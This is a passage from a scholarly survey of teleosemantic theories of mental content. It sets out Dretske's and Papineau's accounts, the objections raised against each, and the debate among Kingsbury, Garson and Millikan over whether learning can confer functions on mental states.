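Fodor's objection that recruitment would have to be free of error also applies to the 1988 account. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, applies Dretske's theory to his cat, Zoey. When she was a kitten, Zoey got food whenever she happened to go to her dish after hearing someone pour food into it, and now the sound makes her come running. If the sound of pouring marbles sets off the same internal state, Richardson says, the state misrepresents. But this example raises the same difficulty as Fodor's airplane. If the sound of marbles would have set off the state when she was a kitten, the state indicated only *food or marbles*, and learning could not have recruited it for indicating food.

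Rupert's account of Dretske contains a good reply. The state may well have indicated only *food or marbles*, but the cat's running to the dish was reinforced only on occasions when there was food in it. The history of reinforcement therefore picks out food from the things the state indicated. Rupert's own example is a state that responds to cows and sometimes to horses. If the learner's responses succeeded because of cows, the state acquires the function of indicating cows, even though the probability of a cow, given the state, is less than one.

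This reply allows for mistakes during training, but it changes the theory. If the state never indicated cows, learning can't have recruited it *because* it indicated them. The explanation has to be that cows were present on the occasions that mattered for learning. Dretske could avoid this change by using a weaker notion of indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he hints at one when he describes content as the "maximally indicated state", which suggests that indication comes in degrees, but he did not develop the idea.

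In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske fails to get representation by combining correlation with function, though he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory. Correlation and function might not fit together because a state can be worth acting on even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a squirrel loses 1 unit of food each time it runs from a noise, and loses the equivalent of 100 units through injury if it stays put when a dog is coming. If *p* is the probability of a dog given the squirrel's alarm state, its average loss is 100*p* if it stays and 1 if it runs, so running is better whenever *p* is above 0.01.

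So the alarm can be worth acting on even if it is nearly always false. If a dog is coming on 5 occasions out of 100, running every time loses 100 units and staying every time loses 500. Learning that was sensitive to these losses would put the alarm state in control of running. A state that correlated perfectly with something that made no difference to the squirrel would gain no control over its behaviour. Recruitment depends on how well the resulting behaviour turns out, and a strong correlation is neither necessary nor enough for that.

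Dretske could require only that the state make a dog more probable than usual. This would be better than saying that the alarm indicates a raised *risk* of a dog, which would make false alarms correct. A theory on which functions fix content can probably do without his 1981 arguments that indication requires a probability of one. But indication would then explain less than he wanted, because how much correlation was enough would depend on how harmful the errors were.

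According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan has another objection to combining correlation and function. Her visual system may have the function of producing the right state when she sees something red, but it cannot have the function of ensuring that everybody's RED states correlate with red things, because it cannot influence other people's visual systems. A general correlation is at most a side effect of many visual systems working properly, just as thumping is a side effect of hearts working properly. The objection has less force against learned functions, because the rat's C has to match only the light in the rat's own box, regardless of other rats' states. Even so, the rat's C today cannot help to make C occur at the right times tomorrow.

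### Does content come too late?

Lynne Rudder Baker accuses Dretske of arguing in a circle. Richardson sets out her charge as two claims, both of which she thinks Dretske must accept:

- C has meaning because it has a structuring role in the process by which C causes M.
- C has this structuring role because it has meaning.

Dretske seems committed to the first claim because C gets its function, and therefore its meaning, through recruitment. He says C acquires the function at the moment its indicating F begins to explain something. He needs the second claim if meaning is to explain behaviour. But, as Richardson objects, it is hard to see how a state could be recruited because of a property it doesn't have until it is recruited.

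Ludwig makes a similar objection about timing. By the time C has the function of indicating the light, C already causes the rat to press the bar, so the function can't explain how C came to do this. C came to do it because it indicated the light during training, and indicating is not yet representing. Dretske could avoid this problem by treating past indication as enough for representation, but then nearly everything would represent, since nearly everything that has lasted for any length of time has indicated something.

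Richardson accepts Baker's criticism of the original theory but thinks a small change can save it. Babies have many more connections between their nerve cells than they will keep, and connections that carry no sensory signals disappear. He argues that the surviving indicators have a "standby function" of keeping their information available in case the animal needs it. A state could then have meaning before it controlled any movement, and the first of Baker's claims would be false. This breaks the circle, but it gives content to far too much. An indicator indicates many things, and a connection that survives because signals often pass along it has not been selected for indicating any one of them. Dretske could use the success of the rat's pressing to narrow down what its internal state means, but a state on standby has not yet guided any successful behaviour.

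Dretske answered Ludwig at a meeting in 1991. Ludwig reports him as saying that representational properties explain behaviour by pointing to the properties that really caused it. On this view, saying that the rat presses because it believes the light is on tells us that C's control over pressing goes back to C's having indicated the light. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't just mention the past indication. One answer is that we usually don't know enough to do so. Someone watching the rat can find the belief explanation useful without knowing which brain state C is or how long the training took.

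Ludwig also has a more formal argument against using content as the explanation. On Dretske's account, "C represents F" means that C came to cause some movement because it indicated F. Substituting this into "C causes M because C represents F" gives:

C causes M because (C causes some movement because C indicated F).

The part in brackets already includes C's causing a movement, which is what we wanted to explain. It also includes the claim that one fact explains another, and Ludwig argues that a fact about what explains C's behaviour can't itself be the explanation; the explanation is just that C indicated F.

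Suppose someone's skin is said to be peeling because of sunburn. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. The remark is informative, but the damage makes the skin peel, and the sun caused the damage. That the damage counts as sunburn isn't a further cause. If content works like this, the pointer reply is right about why mentioning beliefs is useful, but Ludwig is also right that beliefs are not themselves structuring causes in virtue of their content. Dretske's account would then fall short of what *Explaining Behavior* set out to show.

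Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, think that even past indication is not the real cause. They argue that Dretske can treat facts about meaning as structuring causes only if he distinguishes meanings so finely that the result is deeply counterintuitive, and that even these finely distinguished facts are worse candidates than the facts about information that partly constitute them. They conclude that the real structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation, that is, facts that certain conditions occurred together.

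For example, suppose the rat learned from forty rewarded presses, and that on each press C occurred, the light was on and food arrived. If C had also occurred now and then in the dark, while the rat was asleep, C would not strictly have indicated the light, but the training would have gone exactly as it did. The same is true if C and the light had coincided forty times by luck. The forty occasions changed the rat, whatever the general connection between C and the light.

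The best reply on Dretske's behalf is that C occurred on forty occasions when the light was on because the rat's eyes and brain respond to light, not by luck. Similarly, we say that selection favoured hearts for pumping, although pumping helps an animal only through particular heartbeats. This is a fairly good defence of the claim that indication explains behaviour, at least if indication allows exceptions. It doesn't show that content explains behaviour, though, because C indicated the light before it represented anything.

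According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), other critics commonly complained that Dretske had explained why a *type* of state causes a *type* of movement, but not what content contributes each time someone acts. Dretske can reply that each press is a case of C's causing M, and that whatever explains the general connection also helps to explain the particular case. But then content contributes to each press only through what it did during training.

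### Beliefs without a fixed movement

Unlike the rat's belief, most human beliefs are not tied to a particular movement. Ludwig gives the example of believing that someone has insulted you. A timid person may do nothing, an angry one may return the insult or plan revenge, and either may react differently next week. If learning recruited the belief to cause one movement, M, the belief's content might help to explain M, but it would not explain anything else the belief leads people to do.

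Dretske could say that learning recruits a state to influence behaviour in combination with other beliefs and desires, rather than to cause one particular movement. Ludwig considers this reply but thinks reinforcement is too simple to recruit a state in that way. Food can strengthen the connection between C and pressing because it arrives when the rat presses. It's much less clear how a reinforcer could give a state the right influence over actions a person has never performed, in combination with beliefs they don't yet have.

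Lockery and Stich accept that Dretske has found a kind of representation that could help explain what animals do, but they think it is a poor model of human thought. For example, someone who believes that there is a toothpick on the table may pick it up, ignore it or tell a friend where it is. Dretske would have to explain how learning recruited one state for all of these responses.

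## Papineau's account: learning selects beliefs and desires for their effects

David Papineau's theory starts from the fact that how people act on a belief depends on what they want, which is the feature of belief that caused Dretske the most trouble. Papineau therefore asks what desires are for before asking what beliefs are for, and he counts learning among the processes that can give either a function.

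Papineau's *Representation and explanation* (1984) starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. On this view, the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru is a link in a causal chain from the senses to the muscles, and nothing in the chain explains what the belief has to do with Lima. Papineau argues that neither simple causal relations nor the social usefulness of interpreting people can explain this connection, and that we have to ask what the parts of the cognitive mechanism are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with mentioning learning as a source of functions two years before Dretske appealed to conditioning.

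Papineau's book *Reality and Representation* (1987) treats learning as a selection process. According to *Naturalistic Representation* (Devitt 1991), a long review of the book, its main claims are that a type of belief has the function of being present when its truth condition obtains, and that a type of desire has the function of bringing about its satisfaction condition. Papineau meant both claims to cover states that people acquire during their lives.

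In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) takes the purpose of a desire to be its selected-effect function. He writes in the chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation* that "some past selection mechanism has favoured that desire" because of an effect it had. He adds that, strictly, selection favours an ability to have desires of that kind. This wording allows the mechanism to be either natural selection or learning, as when a pigeon presses a bar to get food. A desire therefore has a genuine purpose without being innate if learning selected it for its results, and so does a belief if learning selected it for the condition it occurred with.

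The qualification about abilities makes sense because a sleeping pigeon does not want to press the bar, though it still has the learned ability to form that desire. But the qualification also allows a reading on which learning matters less. If evolution favoured a general ability to form desires for whatever turns out to be rewarding, the pigeon's desire might get its function from that ability, as it would on Millikan's account of derived functions.

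### Desires first, beliefs second

A selected-effect function is an effect, and beliefs seem to have no effects of their own, so it is hard to see what function they could have. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau points out that the belief that grass is green is not designed to produce any specific result. A desire for ice cream does have a specific result, eating ice cream.

He therefore explains desires first. A desire's satisfaction condition is the result it has the function of producing. Beliefs have the function of helping to produce whatever results a person's current desires aim at, and a belief's truth condition is the condition that makes the actions it prompts succeed. Desires also depend on beliefs, since a desire usually cannot fulfil its function unless some beliefs fulfil theirs. But desires do not normally have the function of producing true beliefs.

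Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 that truth is what makes actions succeed, and several later philosophers developed the idea without mentioning functions. Papineau thinks the idea is incomplete. If truth is whatever leads to satisfied desires, and satisfaction is whatever results from true beliefs, each is defined in terms of the other and neither is settled. When a woman opens the fridge, we could say that she wants ice cream and believes there is some inside, or that she wants milk and believes there is milk inside. Either way, she will get what she wants if her belief is true. Papineau settles what she desires by asking what the desire was selected to produce.

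Papineau also considers two ways of settling what a desire is for without appealing to functions. According to Bertrand Russell, a desire is for whatever makes it go away. But eating salted peanuts can make someone want more of them, and a person who can't have something may stop wanting it. According to Dretske, as Papineau reads him, a desire is for whatever reinforces the behaviour it prompts. Papineau replies that, after many successful trips to the corner shop for chocolate, he still has no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. People can work out that a trip to the shop is a means to chocolate, so they don't need reinforcement to make them like the trip.

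This is a good objection to Dretske, but it is awkward for Papineau, who also relies on learning. If success often fails to strengthen the behaviour that led to it, then success often selects nothing. Papineau can say that chocolate's effects preserve the desire for chocolate, even if they don't preserve a liking for the shop. He then needs to explain how learning preserves or eliminates desires themselves, and the example of a pigeon learning to press a bar does little to show this.

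### Food in the fridge

The 2016 chapter puts the theory in a form that applies to animals with or without desires. Papineau distinguishes the mechanism that produces a representation from the system that uses it, which he calls the consumer. The schema then runs as follows:

1. The consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B.
2. The consumer has the function of achieving some end, E.
3. C is the condition that ensures that B brings about E.
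4. The producer therefore has the function of producing R when C obtains, and R has the content C.

Suppose a hungry man walks to the kitchen and opens the fridge. R is a state of his brain, B is going to the fridge, E is getting food, and C is that there is food in the fridge. If his flatmate has eaten everything, R is false. *Is Representation Rife?* adds that the causes of the belief don't matter. Even if the man is so forgetful that last week's shopping usually causes R, he still believes that there is food in the fridge *now*, because only food that is there now will make his trip succeed.

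R can also serve desires other than hunger. If the man is about to go on holiday and wants to leave the fridge empty, R leads him to look for a bin bag. If he has a guest, he may tell her to help herself. B and E differ each time, but each action succeeds only if there is food in the fridge. Papineau can therefore give the belief one content even though it isn't tied to any one movement.

Even if there is food in the fridge, the trip can fail, because the door might be locked or the floor might give way. Devitt objects that truth does not guarantee success, because the satisfaction of many desires depends on nature, on other people and on economic circumstances that nobody's true beliefs will change. Papineau can answer part of this objection. On his account, a true belief has to ensure success only if the other beliefs behind the action are also true, and we work out the truth conditions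 of all of them together, as we solve simultaneous equations. If the man wrongly thinks the fridge is unlocked, the failure is due to that belief.

But he may have no belief about the floor. Papineau also requires the action to follow validly from the person's beliefs, and "there is food in the fridge" does not entail "I will get food by walking there" without a premise about the floor. The man's failure therefore doesn't count against the account. However, few everyday actions would meet this standard, and the learning that Papineau appeals to could only have come from everyday actions. The man's history provides a better answer. The floor held whether or not he found food, so it was the food that distinguished his successful trips from the others.

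### Where a desire's job ends

Eating ice cream also fills the stomach, then nourishes the body, and may eventually help someone have children. If a desire for ice cream has all these effects among its functions, why is it not a desire for nourishment or for children?

Papineau answers that a desire, like the heart, has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is responsible for. A desire for water has performed its function once it has got water into the body, even if a faulty stomach then makes the water useless. Similarly, sexual desire has not failed if sex does not lead to conception, because the fault may lie in the reproductive organs.

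Fodor's best-known objection to teleosemantics concerns the frog, which probably has no desires. A frog snaps its tongue at any small, black, moving thing, so it is unclear why the signal that controls its tongue should represent flies. Papineau answers that specks of dirt do a frog no good. But an uneaten fly does it no good either, which suggests that the content is *stomach filler* or *nutrient source*. In *Is Representation Rife?* he allowed the content to vary with the system we consider, so that the same signal is about flies for the prey-catching system and about nutrients for the digestive system. By 2016 he thought that only the prey-catching system counts, because the signal is a component of that system, whereas we can explain how catching and swallowing together fill the stomach without mentioning the signal.

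The idea is harder to apply to learned desires. In the 1993 chapter, Papineau imagines a woman who keeps wanting to visit a certain spot in a park and doesn't know whether it's for the flowers or the restful atmosphere. He says there is still a fact about which past effect preserved the desire, and that this effect is what she wants. If it was the rest, then she wants rest. But if a brass band starts playing there, the desire still gets her to the spot, and the band is to blame if she can't rest. By the test of the faulty stomach, then, the specific function of her desire is only to get her to the spot, which conflicts with the 1993 account.

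A note to the 1993 chapter suggests a solution. Papineau says there that a desire is specifically for the result it makes us pursue whether or not we think that result will lead to anything else. If the woman stops going once she knows about the band, she wanted the rest, and if she keeps going, she wanted to be at that spot. This seems right, but it identifies her desire by what she would do now, so someone who relied on it heavily would have less use for the history of her visits.

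### Indication or success

Dretske looks for the content of a state in what it indicates, whereas Papineau looks for it in what makes the resulting behaviour succeed. These usually coincide. They come apart in the case of the rat and the light. In training, the light was on exactly when the bar was connected to the food dispenser. An experimenter who later separated the two would get these results whenever the rat's inner state C occurred:

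| Situation | Dretske's content: *the light is on* | Papineau's content: *pressing will bring food* |
|---|---|---|
| Light on, bar connected | True | True |
| Light on, bar disconnected | True | False |
| Light off, bar connected | False | True |
| Light off, bar disconnected | False | False |

In the third row, stray activity in the visual system makes the rat press the bar. The rat gets a meal, so C is true on Papineau's account.

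Papineau's approach avoids several difficulties in Dretske's. C need not guarantee anything during training, so false alarms are not a problem. If C occurred ten times in the dark and the rat pressed without reward, those presses did not help to establish the habit and have no bearing on what C represents. Distal content also poses no special problem, because the success of a trip to the kitchen depends on food being in the fridge, not on the light that reaches the eye.

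In 1987 Papineau still required a belief of a given type to "have had a history of usually being true". Devitt objected, much as Godfrey-Smith did against Dretske, that an animal's alarms can be worth having even if most of them are false from the start. By 1993 Papineau held that the circumstances in which people form a belief need not correlate in any definite way with those in which it is true. The vervet calls in the 2016 chapter fit this later view, since he supposes that most of them are false.

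Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, which Papineau discusses at length, is meant to show that success does not determine what a state represents. The kimu are simple creatures, and the snorf hunt them at dawn. A mutation makes one kimu able to see red and inclined to approach it. It climbs hills at dawn to be nearer the red sky, and the snorf cannot catch it because they climb badly. Its descendants spread. Approaching something red benefits a kimu only if doing so takes the kimu away from the snorf. Papineau's theory therefore implies that the kimu's state represents something like *no snorf here*. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red, since no kimu need ever have noticed a snorf.

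Papineau accepts the result for a creature whose colour vision does nothing else. If the kimu also used the state to find apples or avoid blood, the presence of something red might well be the condition that made all these activities succeed. Similarly, if the rat also used C to find the bright end of its box or to keep out of the glare, some of these activities would succeed only if the light was on. Papineau could then agree with Dretske about C's content, although he would still derive that content from what the rat does.

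### Selection within one life

The 2016 chapter explains most directly how learning is supposed to create functions. Natural selection depends on some organisms leaving more offspring than others. Learning, Papineau says, depends instead on differences in the "reproduction" of cognitive or behavioural items within one individual. A pigeon in a box might at first turn round, flap and peck about equally often. Pecking brings grain, so after a few days the pigeon does little else. Pecking has spread through the pigeon's behaviour somewhat as a gene spreads through a population, and on this account its function is to bring grain. The quotation marks around "reproduction" are Papineau's, and it is open to dispute whether learning is enough like natural selection to create functions.

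Besides the selection of genes for a particular trait, Papineau identifies three sources of function: learning, Millikan's derived functions, and the inheritance of traits by routes other than genes. Children may pick up parasites from their parents, but also habits and ways of thinking. If a way of thinking passed on like this makes people more likely to survive and have children, it can spread by ordinary natural selection and acquire a function, although no gene for it has spread. This takes generations, so of the three only learning gives a new state a function because of that state's own effects within one life.

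Selection by learning helps with one of Devitt's better objections to Papineau's 1987 book. Devitt says that hair has a function, but that it is very implausible that each hair has a function of its own. Similarly, evolution may have given us a mechanism for forming beliefs and desires without giving any particular belief or desire a function. This seems reasonable for evolution. But learning can strengthen one response and weaken another according to the effects of each, so it could give a particular belief or desire its own function.

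Devitt also doubts that we have enough evidence of selection. We can see that hearts pump before we ask whether pumping is their function, but a particular belief has no regular effect. He suspects that Papineau starts with the content we already know a belief to have and then calls this its function. Papineau's 1993 answer is an argument from coincidence. The desire for ice cream probably takes different physical forms in different people, yet it leads them all to ice cream when their beliefs are true. It would be incredible for such different causes to share an effect unless something had selected them for it. If this argument works, it shows that there has been selection of some kind, but not how much of it was learning.

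### Wanting the Redskins to win

The hardest cases for the account are desires that could not have been selected for bringing about what is desired. Devitt's examples include wanting more salt, sugar and fat than is good for us, wanting drugs, wanting to be rich and famous, and his own desire for Washington's American football team, then called the Redskins, to win occasionally.

Harmful desires are the easiest to deal with. Evolution gave our ancestors desires for food, warmth and sex because these went with having descendants often enough, and a taste for sugar can keep its function even where sweets are plentiful. Learning can strengthen a smoker's desire for cigarettes because of what nicotine does to the brain, so a learned desire need not be good for anyone's health. Devitt proposes something similar on Papineau's behalf, that satisfying a desire is psychologically rewarding whether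 or not it helps anyone to reproduce. But he thinks this leaves it unclear which description of the rewarding event gives the desire's content. For example, the smoker's cigarette is also a source of nicotine and a break from work, and the desire could be for any of these.

Some harmful desires, however, cannot have been strengthened by their own satisfaction. A man who wants to drink a deadly poison can do so only once, and drinking it cannot explain why he wanted to.

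A fan's desire for a win raises a different problem, because sitting at home and wanting the Redskins to win has no effect on the score. If they win every week and the wins reward the fan, the wins may preserve his desire, but the desire did not produce them. Similarly, the food in Pavlov's experiment came whether or not the dog salivated. The desire may have other effects, such as making the fan buy a ticket, but it is not a desire to buy a ticket.

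Past effects also cannot explain why someone has a desire that nobody has had before, such as the desire to play the trombone on the moon. Devitt raises the same difficulty about beliefs, since a belief surely has content the first time anyone holds it, before any selection can have taken place.

Papineau replies that concepts combine. He doubts that anyone had thought that old tables make good toothpicks until he wrote it down. The thought still has content because it is built from simpler concepts by a system whose function is to build such thoughts. The woman's desire can likewise get its content from concepts of trombones, playing and the moon, which she has used in other thoughts. The man's concepts of drinking and poison have kept him out of trouble until now. The concepts in the Redskins example are also ones a fan uses when he wants to see the team win and chooses a match to go to.

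This reply can seem ad hoc. The theory began with the claim that a desire is for the result it was selected to produce. When a desire has no such result, Papineau explains its content in another way and keeps the original claim for the desires it fits. A critic might add that if concepts can supply the content of the desire for a win, they could also supply the content of the desire for ice cream, and there would be no need to say what either desire was selected for.

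The suspicion is not quite fair, because Papineau needs concepts to combine for a separate reason. Because snow is always white and grass is always green, actions based on the belief that snow is white succeed if and only if snow is white, but also if and only if grass is green. To avoid giving the belief the wrong content, he has to build its truth condition from what the concepts *snow* and *white* contribute to other beliefs as well. He uses the same method for the belief that all one's actions will fail, which could never lead to success if it were true. Any theory of thought has to explain how people understand new combinations of familiar ideas, so Papineau is entitled to the principle.

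The reply, however, leaves Papineau to explain how simple concepts get their functions. He had put desires first because they have effects of their own, which beliefs lack, and it is even harder to argue that concepts have such effects. In 1987 he said that the purpose of a concept is to let us form certain beliefs. Devitt thought this might work but called it "very swift". In 2016 Papineau says only that concepts like *table* and *toothpick* "might" get their functions through learning.

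Suppose a child acquires a concept from using toothpicks after dinner. Her attempts to clean her teeth succeed when she picks up a toothpick, but they would succeed equally well with a matchstick. If she used the concept only for cleaning her teeth, its content would be something like *thing for picking teeth*, and she would be right to apply it to a matchstick.

The child also uses the concept in other ways. She may be sent to fetch the toothpicks and come back with matches. In discussing language, Papineau observes that children are encouraged when they speak correctly and discouraged when they don't, so some of their concepts have the function of matching the usage of the people around them. This could exclude matches from the child's concept of toothpicks, by making the concept's success depend partly on how other people already use theirs.

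## Whether learning creates functions or passes on evolved ones

On Papineau's account, a pigeon's learned pecking has the function of bringing grain because learning selected it for that result. But natural selection shaped the pigeon's ability to learn. If the pigeon's brain evolved to produce whatever behaviour brings food, pecking might instead inherit its function from that evolved mechanism.

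Both explanations give ordinary pecking the same function, but they rely on different facts. If learning itself confers functions, a state needs only the right kind of learning history to have one. If learning only passes on evolved functions, almost any kind of learning will do, but the state needs an evolved mechanism behind it.

### Selection by consequences

The comparison between learning and natural selection is older than teleosemantics. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist known for his work on operant conditioning, drew it in the 1950s and built his 1981 article "Selection by Consequences" around it. He argued that consequences select at three levels: survival and reproduction select genes, reinforcers select behaviour within one animal's life, and effects on a whole group select its cultural practices.

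Skinner thought that operant conditioning made up for a weakness in evolution. In a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he writes that natural selection prepares an organism "only for a future that resembles the selecting past". A rat with only instincts could not deal with a bar that dispenses food, but one that can learn from reinforcers may soon press it.

Skinner compared learning to natural selection to explain behaviour, not to show that inner states represent anything. His analogy still gives Papineau the variation he needs among an animal's responses, and the consequences that favour some of them. But it has no clear counterpart of parents and offspring. Genes spread because cells copy them, whereas if a pigeon pecks on Monday and again on Tuesday, it isn't obvious that the first peck produced the second.

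### What selection requires

According to Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, this gap matters, and closing it would still not give Papineau what he wants. Her argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. If beliefs get functions from learning in the way Papineau proposes, then a selection process must have produced either the beliefs or the concepts in them.
2. A selection process involves copying. It also involves variation, and an environment that affects which variants get copied more.
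3. Many human beliefs arise without any such process.
4. So selection of beliefs cannot explain how learned beliefs in general have functions.
5. Learning might select concepts instead, and so give concepts functions.
6. But a whole does not get a function merely because its parts have functions.
7. So selection of concepts would not give beliefs functions either.

The account of selection comes from David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn, who wrote about immune systems and behaviour as well as evolution. They required repeated cycles of replication, and Kingsbury relaxes this only by allowing the copies to be inaccurate. She uses rocks on a beach to explain why copying matters. Waves turn soft rocks into sand sooner than hard ones, so the rocks that remain are mostly hard. The waves have sorted the rocks, but nobody would say that a rock's hardness is for surviving the waves. Hardness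 could have a function if rocks reproduced and passed it on.

For B to be a copy of A, Kingsbury requires at least that

- A and B have some properties in common,
- A causes B to come into existence, and
- B would have lacked some of those common properties if A had lacked them.

She does not claim that these conditions are enough. Last week's food gave someone the energy to get this week's food, so what is in their stomach now meets all three conditions, but it isn't a copy of what was there last week.

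One might object that even pecking fails to meet the conditions, because Monday's peck doesn't produce Tuesday's. An inner state of the pigeon causes both, just as the same bone marrow produces two red blood cells without either descending from the other. Kingsbury replies that hearts, the standard example of things with selected-effect functions, would fail for the same reason, since a mother's heart doesn't directly cause her child's heart to exist. She therefore accepts that operant conditioning may well be a selection process.

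Human trial and error is harder to fit. Kingsbury imagines spending five years finding out how to grow good tomatoes. She plants two varieties in untreated soil and keeps the one that does better. She then tries it in more acidic and less acidic soil, and only the extra acid helps. Finally she adds nutrients, and the tomatoes thrive. Each partly successful hypothesis leads to a modified version, and she drops the rest, so the hypotheses seem to form a family tree.

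The winning hypothesis, however, doesn't reproduce. Kingsbury stops modifying it because it works, and it becomes a belief, so it has only survived, like the hard rocks. She could say instead that each year's planting is a copy of the last, or that each recollection of the belief is a copy of the one before, but then the problem about common causes returns. She concludes that trial and error may sometimes be selection, though it takes a carefully chosen example to make this plausible.

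Many beliefs do not involve trial and error. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France may simply believe it. The reader forgets the typeface and the position of the sentence on the page, but these were not rival beliefs, and the reader need not have considered any other capital. The belief also need not bring any benefit. Kingsbury allows that people may get satisfaction from acquiring well-supported beliefs, which would be an internal reward, but a reward cannot select among alternatives if there are none. This is a strong objection to any general claim that learning selects beliefs, because people learn so much from others.

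Kingsbury finds only one human example in Papineau, a child who gets approval for saying "blue" while pointing at blue things. She argues that this could explain at most a belief about the word. Infants can distinguish colours at four months, long before anyone could reward them for naming one. She adds that children do not need such feedback to learn the words of their first language, and that Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* discredited the conditioning model of how they learn them.

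Infants form concepts early, which also makes it harder to say that learning selects concepts. Rewards would have to depend on what a concept enables its owner to do, and small infants cannot do much. Kingsbury suggests that they might still benefit socially, or enjoy dividing up the world more finely, but she says that nobody has done the research. The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini describes concept acquisition as selection from structures already present in the organism, with experience determining which ones develop. In Kingsbury's terms this may only be sorting, because some structures last and others disappear, but none multiplies.

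Suppose that learning does select concepts after all. Kingsbury compares a belief to a can-opener, which has a blade for cutting the lid, a cog for turning the blade and a handle for turning the cog. If these parts came from other devices and fell together by accident, the result might open cans, and each part would still have its function, but the whole would not have the function of opening cans.

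The example shows that functional parts are not enough to give the whole a function. But on Papineau's account, a system whose function is to build thoughts assembles them from familiar concepts, so they don't come together by accident. If that system evolved, it could give new beliefs functions. This is a good answer to Kingsbury, but a new belief's function would then come from the system that built it, as in Millikan's theory, rather than from selection of the belief itself.

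Kingsbury mentions another possible solution, which is that beliefs have content because their concepts do, without having functions of their own. This would be enough for a theory of content, but Papineau would have to give up his 1987 claim that beliefs themselves have functions.

### Functions without copies

The philosopher Justin Garson rejects the demand for copying. In papers published in 2011 and 2017 he developed a generalized selected-effects theory, on which an item can gain a function by outlasting its rivals. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, apply the theory to learned representations and answer Kingsbury directly. They say that a trait's function is the effect that contributed to "the differential reproduction, or the differential persistence, of that trait". Together with a condition they add about populations, this means that an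 item has the function of producing an effect E if

- the item belongs to a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing,
- some members have lasted better or reproduced more than others, and
- producing E in the past contributed to this item's lasting or reproducing as it did.

They call it "highly arbitrary" to restrict functions to things that reproduce. An item's function is supposed to explain why the item is there, and its past effects can explain that whether it had descendants or merely survived.

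The rat in the box can meet these conditions. A single press lasts only a moment, so the members of the population have to be the rat's tendencies to press, groom, sniff and turn round, or the neural pathways behind them. These compete for the rat's time, since a rat that presses more has less time to groom. The tendency to press comes to dominate because pressing has brought food, so its function is to bring food, whether or not one press counts as a copy of another.

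Garson and Papineau give an example involving synapses, the connections between neurons. A rat enters a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons is active when it sees something red and another when it sees something blue, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. Suppose that, because the rat gets food when it bites red things but not when it bites blue ones, its brain keeps the "red" synapse and eliminates the "blue" one. The surviving synapse then has the function of causing feeding, because that effect explains why it survived.

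On Papineau's approach, activation of this synapse has the content *edible*, because feeding succeeds when the thing is edible. Neander would say the content is *red*, because the synapse still functions properly if a red thing turns out to be inedible. Papineau and Dretske disagree in much the same way about the rat and the light. The disagreement does not affect the claim that learning has created a new function.

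Cao objected in 2012 that a single synapse has too little information to represent anything as distant as food, since it has access only to the chemicals in its own gap. Garson and Papineau reply that content depends on what makes the resulting behaviour succeed, and feeding requires food. They add that learning could select a long pathway or a whole group of synapses in the same way.

Garson and Papineau reject one way to save the copying requirement, which is to say that synapses reproduce. A synapse may bring its neuron support that lets the neuron form more synapses, but they compare this to a woman who enjoys her first child so much that she has another. The first child is one of the causes of the second, but not its parent. They also see no reason to think that the new synapses would resemble the successful one more than its failed rivals.

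Because Garson and Papineau don't require copying, they need another explanation of why the rocks' hardness has no function. Their main answer is that the rocks on the beach are not a population in the relevant sense, because how fast one rock wears away doesn't affect the others. The same condition rules out a function for the man's grip on the electrified pole, since his grip hasn't outlasted any rival.

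They also point out that natural selection is often cumulative, with new adaptations building on old ones, whereas nothing further develops once the waves have sorted the rocks. Neural selection can be cumulative too. Nerve fibres from a zebrafish's eye compete for places in a visual part of its brain, and the winners can grow new branches and make more connections.

But functions cannot require cumulative selection, as Garson and Papineau recognise. Between the 1840s and the 1890s, the dark form of the peppered moth went from a small fraction of the peppered moths in Manchester to more than 90 per cent, largely because of industrial pollution. The change need not have built on any earlier adaptation, but many people would say that the dark wings are for camouflage. Similarly, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre in a rat at birth, and after some weeks only one remains connected.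 The remaining neuron usually makes no new connections, yet Garson and Papineau accept that its synapse has a function.

So the condition about populations has to exclude the rocks, which becomes difficult if the example is changed slightly. Suppose that the rocks lie in a narrow gully where the sea throws them against each other. The hard rocks grind down the soft ones, and as the soft ones disappear, the hard ones are hit less often. The rocks now affect one another's chances of lasting, and the hard ones last longer because they wear away their neighbours. By the three conditions, their hardness has the function of wearing away other rocks, which is hardly more plausible than a function of surviving the waves.

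Garson and Papineau could accept this result or restrict functions to parts of living things. The restriction would avoid the result, but they would have to defend it, since they reject the copying requirement as arbitrary. Requiring feedback wouldn't avoid the result, because the grinding feeds back on how long the hard rocks last.

Rats with no "blue" synapse also pose a problem. Suppose that food preserves such a rat's "red" synapse, which would otherwise have withered. This synapse persists because it leads to food, just as the other rat's does, but it has no obvious rival. It would be odd if it had no function for that reason. One could say that it competes with other synapses for the brain's resources, but then one has to say which synapses belong to the population. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, thinks this would be the hardest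 part of showing that such a system is a selection mechanism in its own right.

The trained rat and the rocks differ in many ways besides copying, so none of this shows that Kingsbury is right about copying. But the theory needs a better account of which kinds of persistence create functions.

### New shades and new dances

Millikan's alternative avoids these problems by relying on past selection. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough two-clause definition of a function. An item may have a function F because it is a copy of earlier items that performed F and exists partly because they did. Or it may have F because the device that produced it had F as a function and normally performs F by producing an item of this kind. An item that satisfies the second clause has a derived function.

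Millikan says that her definition covers learned behaviour, and Garson and Papineau list her among those who treat trial and error as a kind of selection. So she allows that learning can create functions. Her view differs from the others in holding that a new state can have a function even if nothing has ever selected it.

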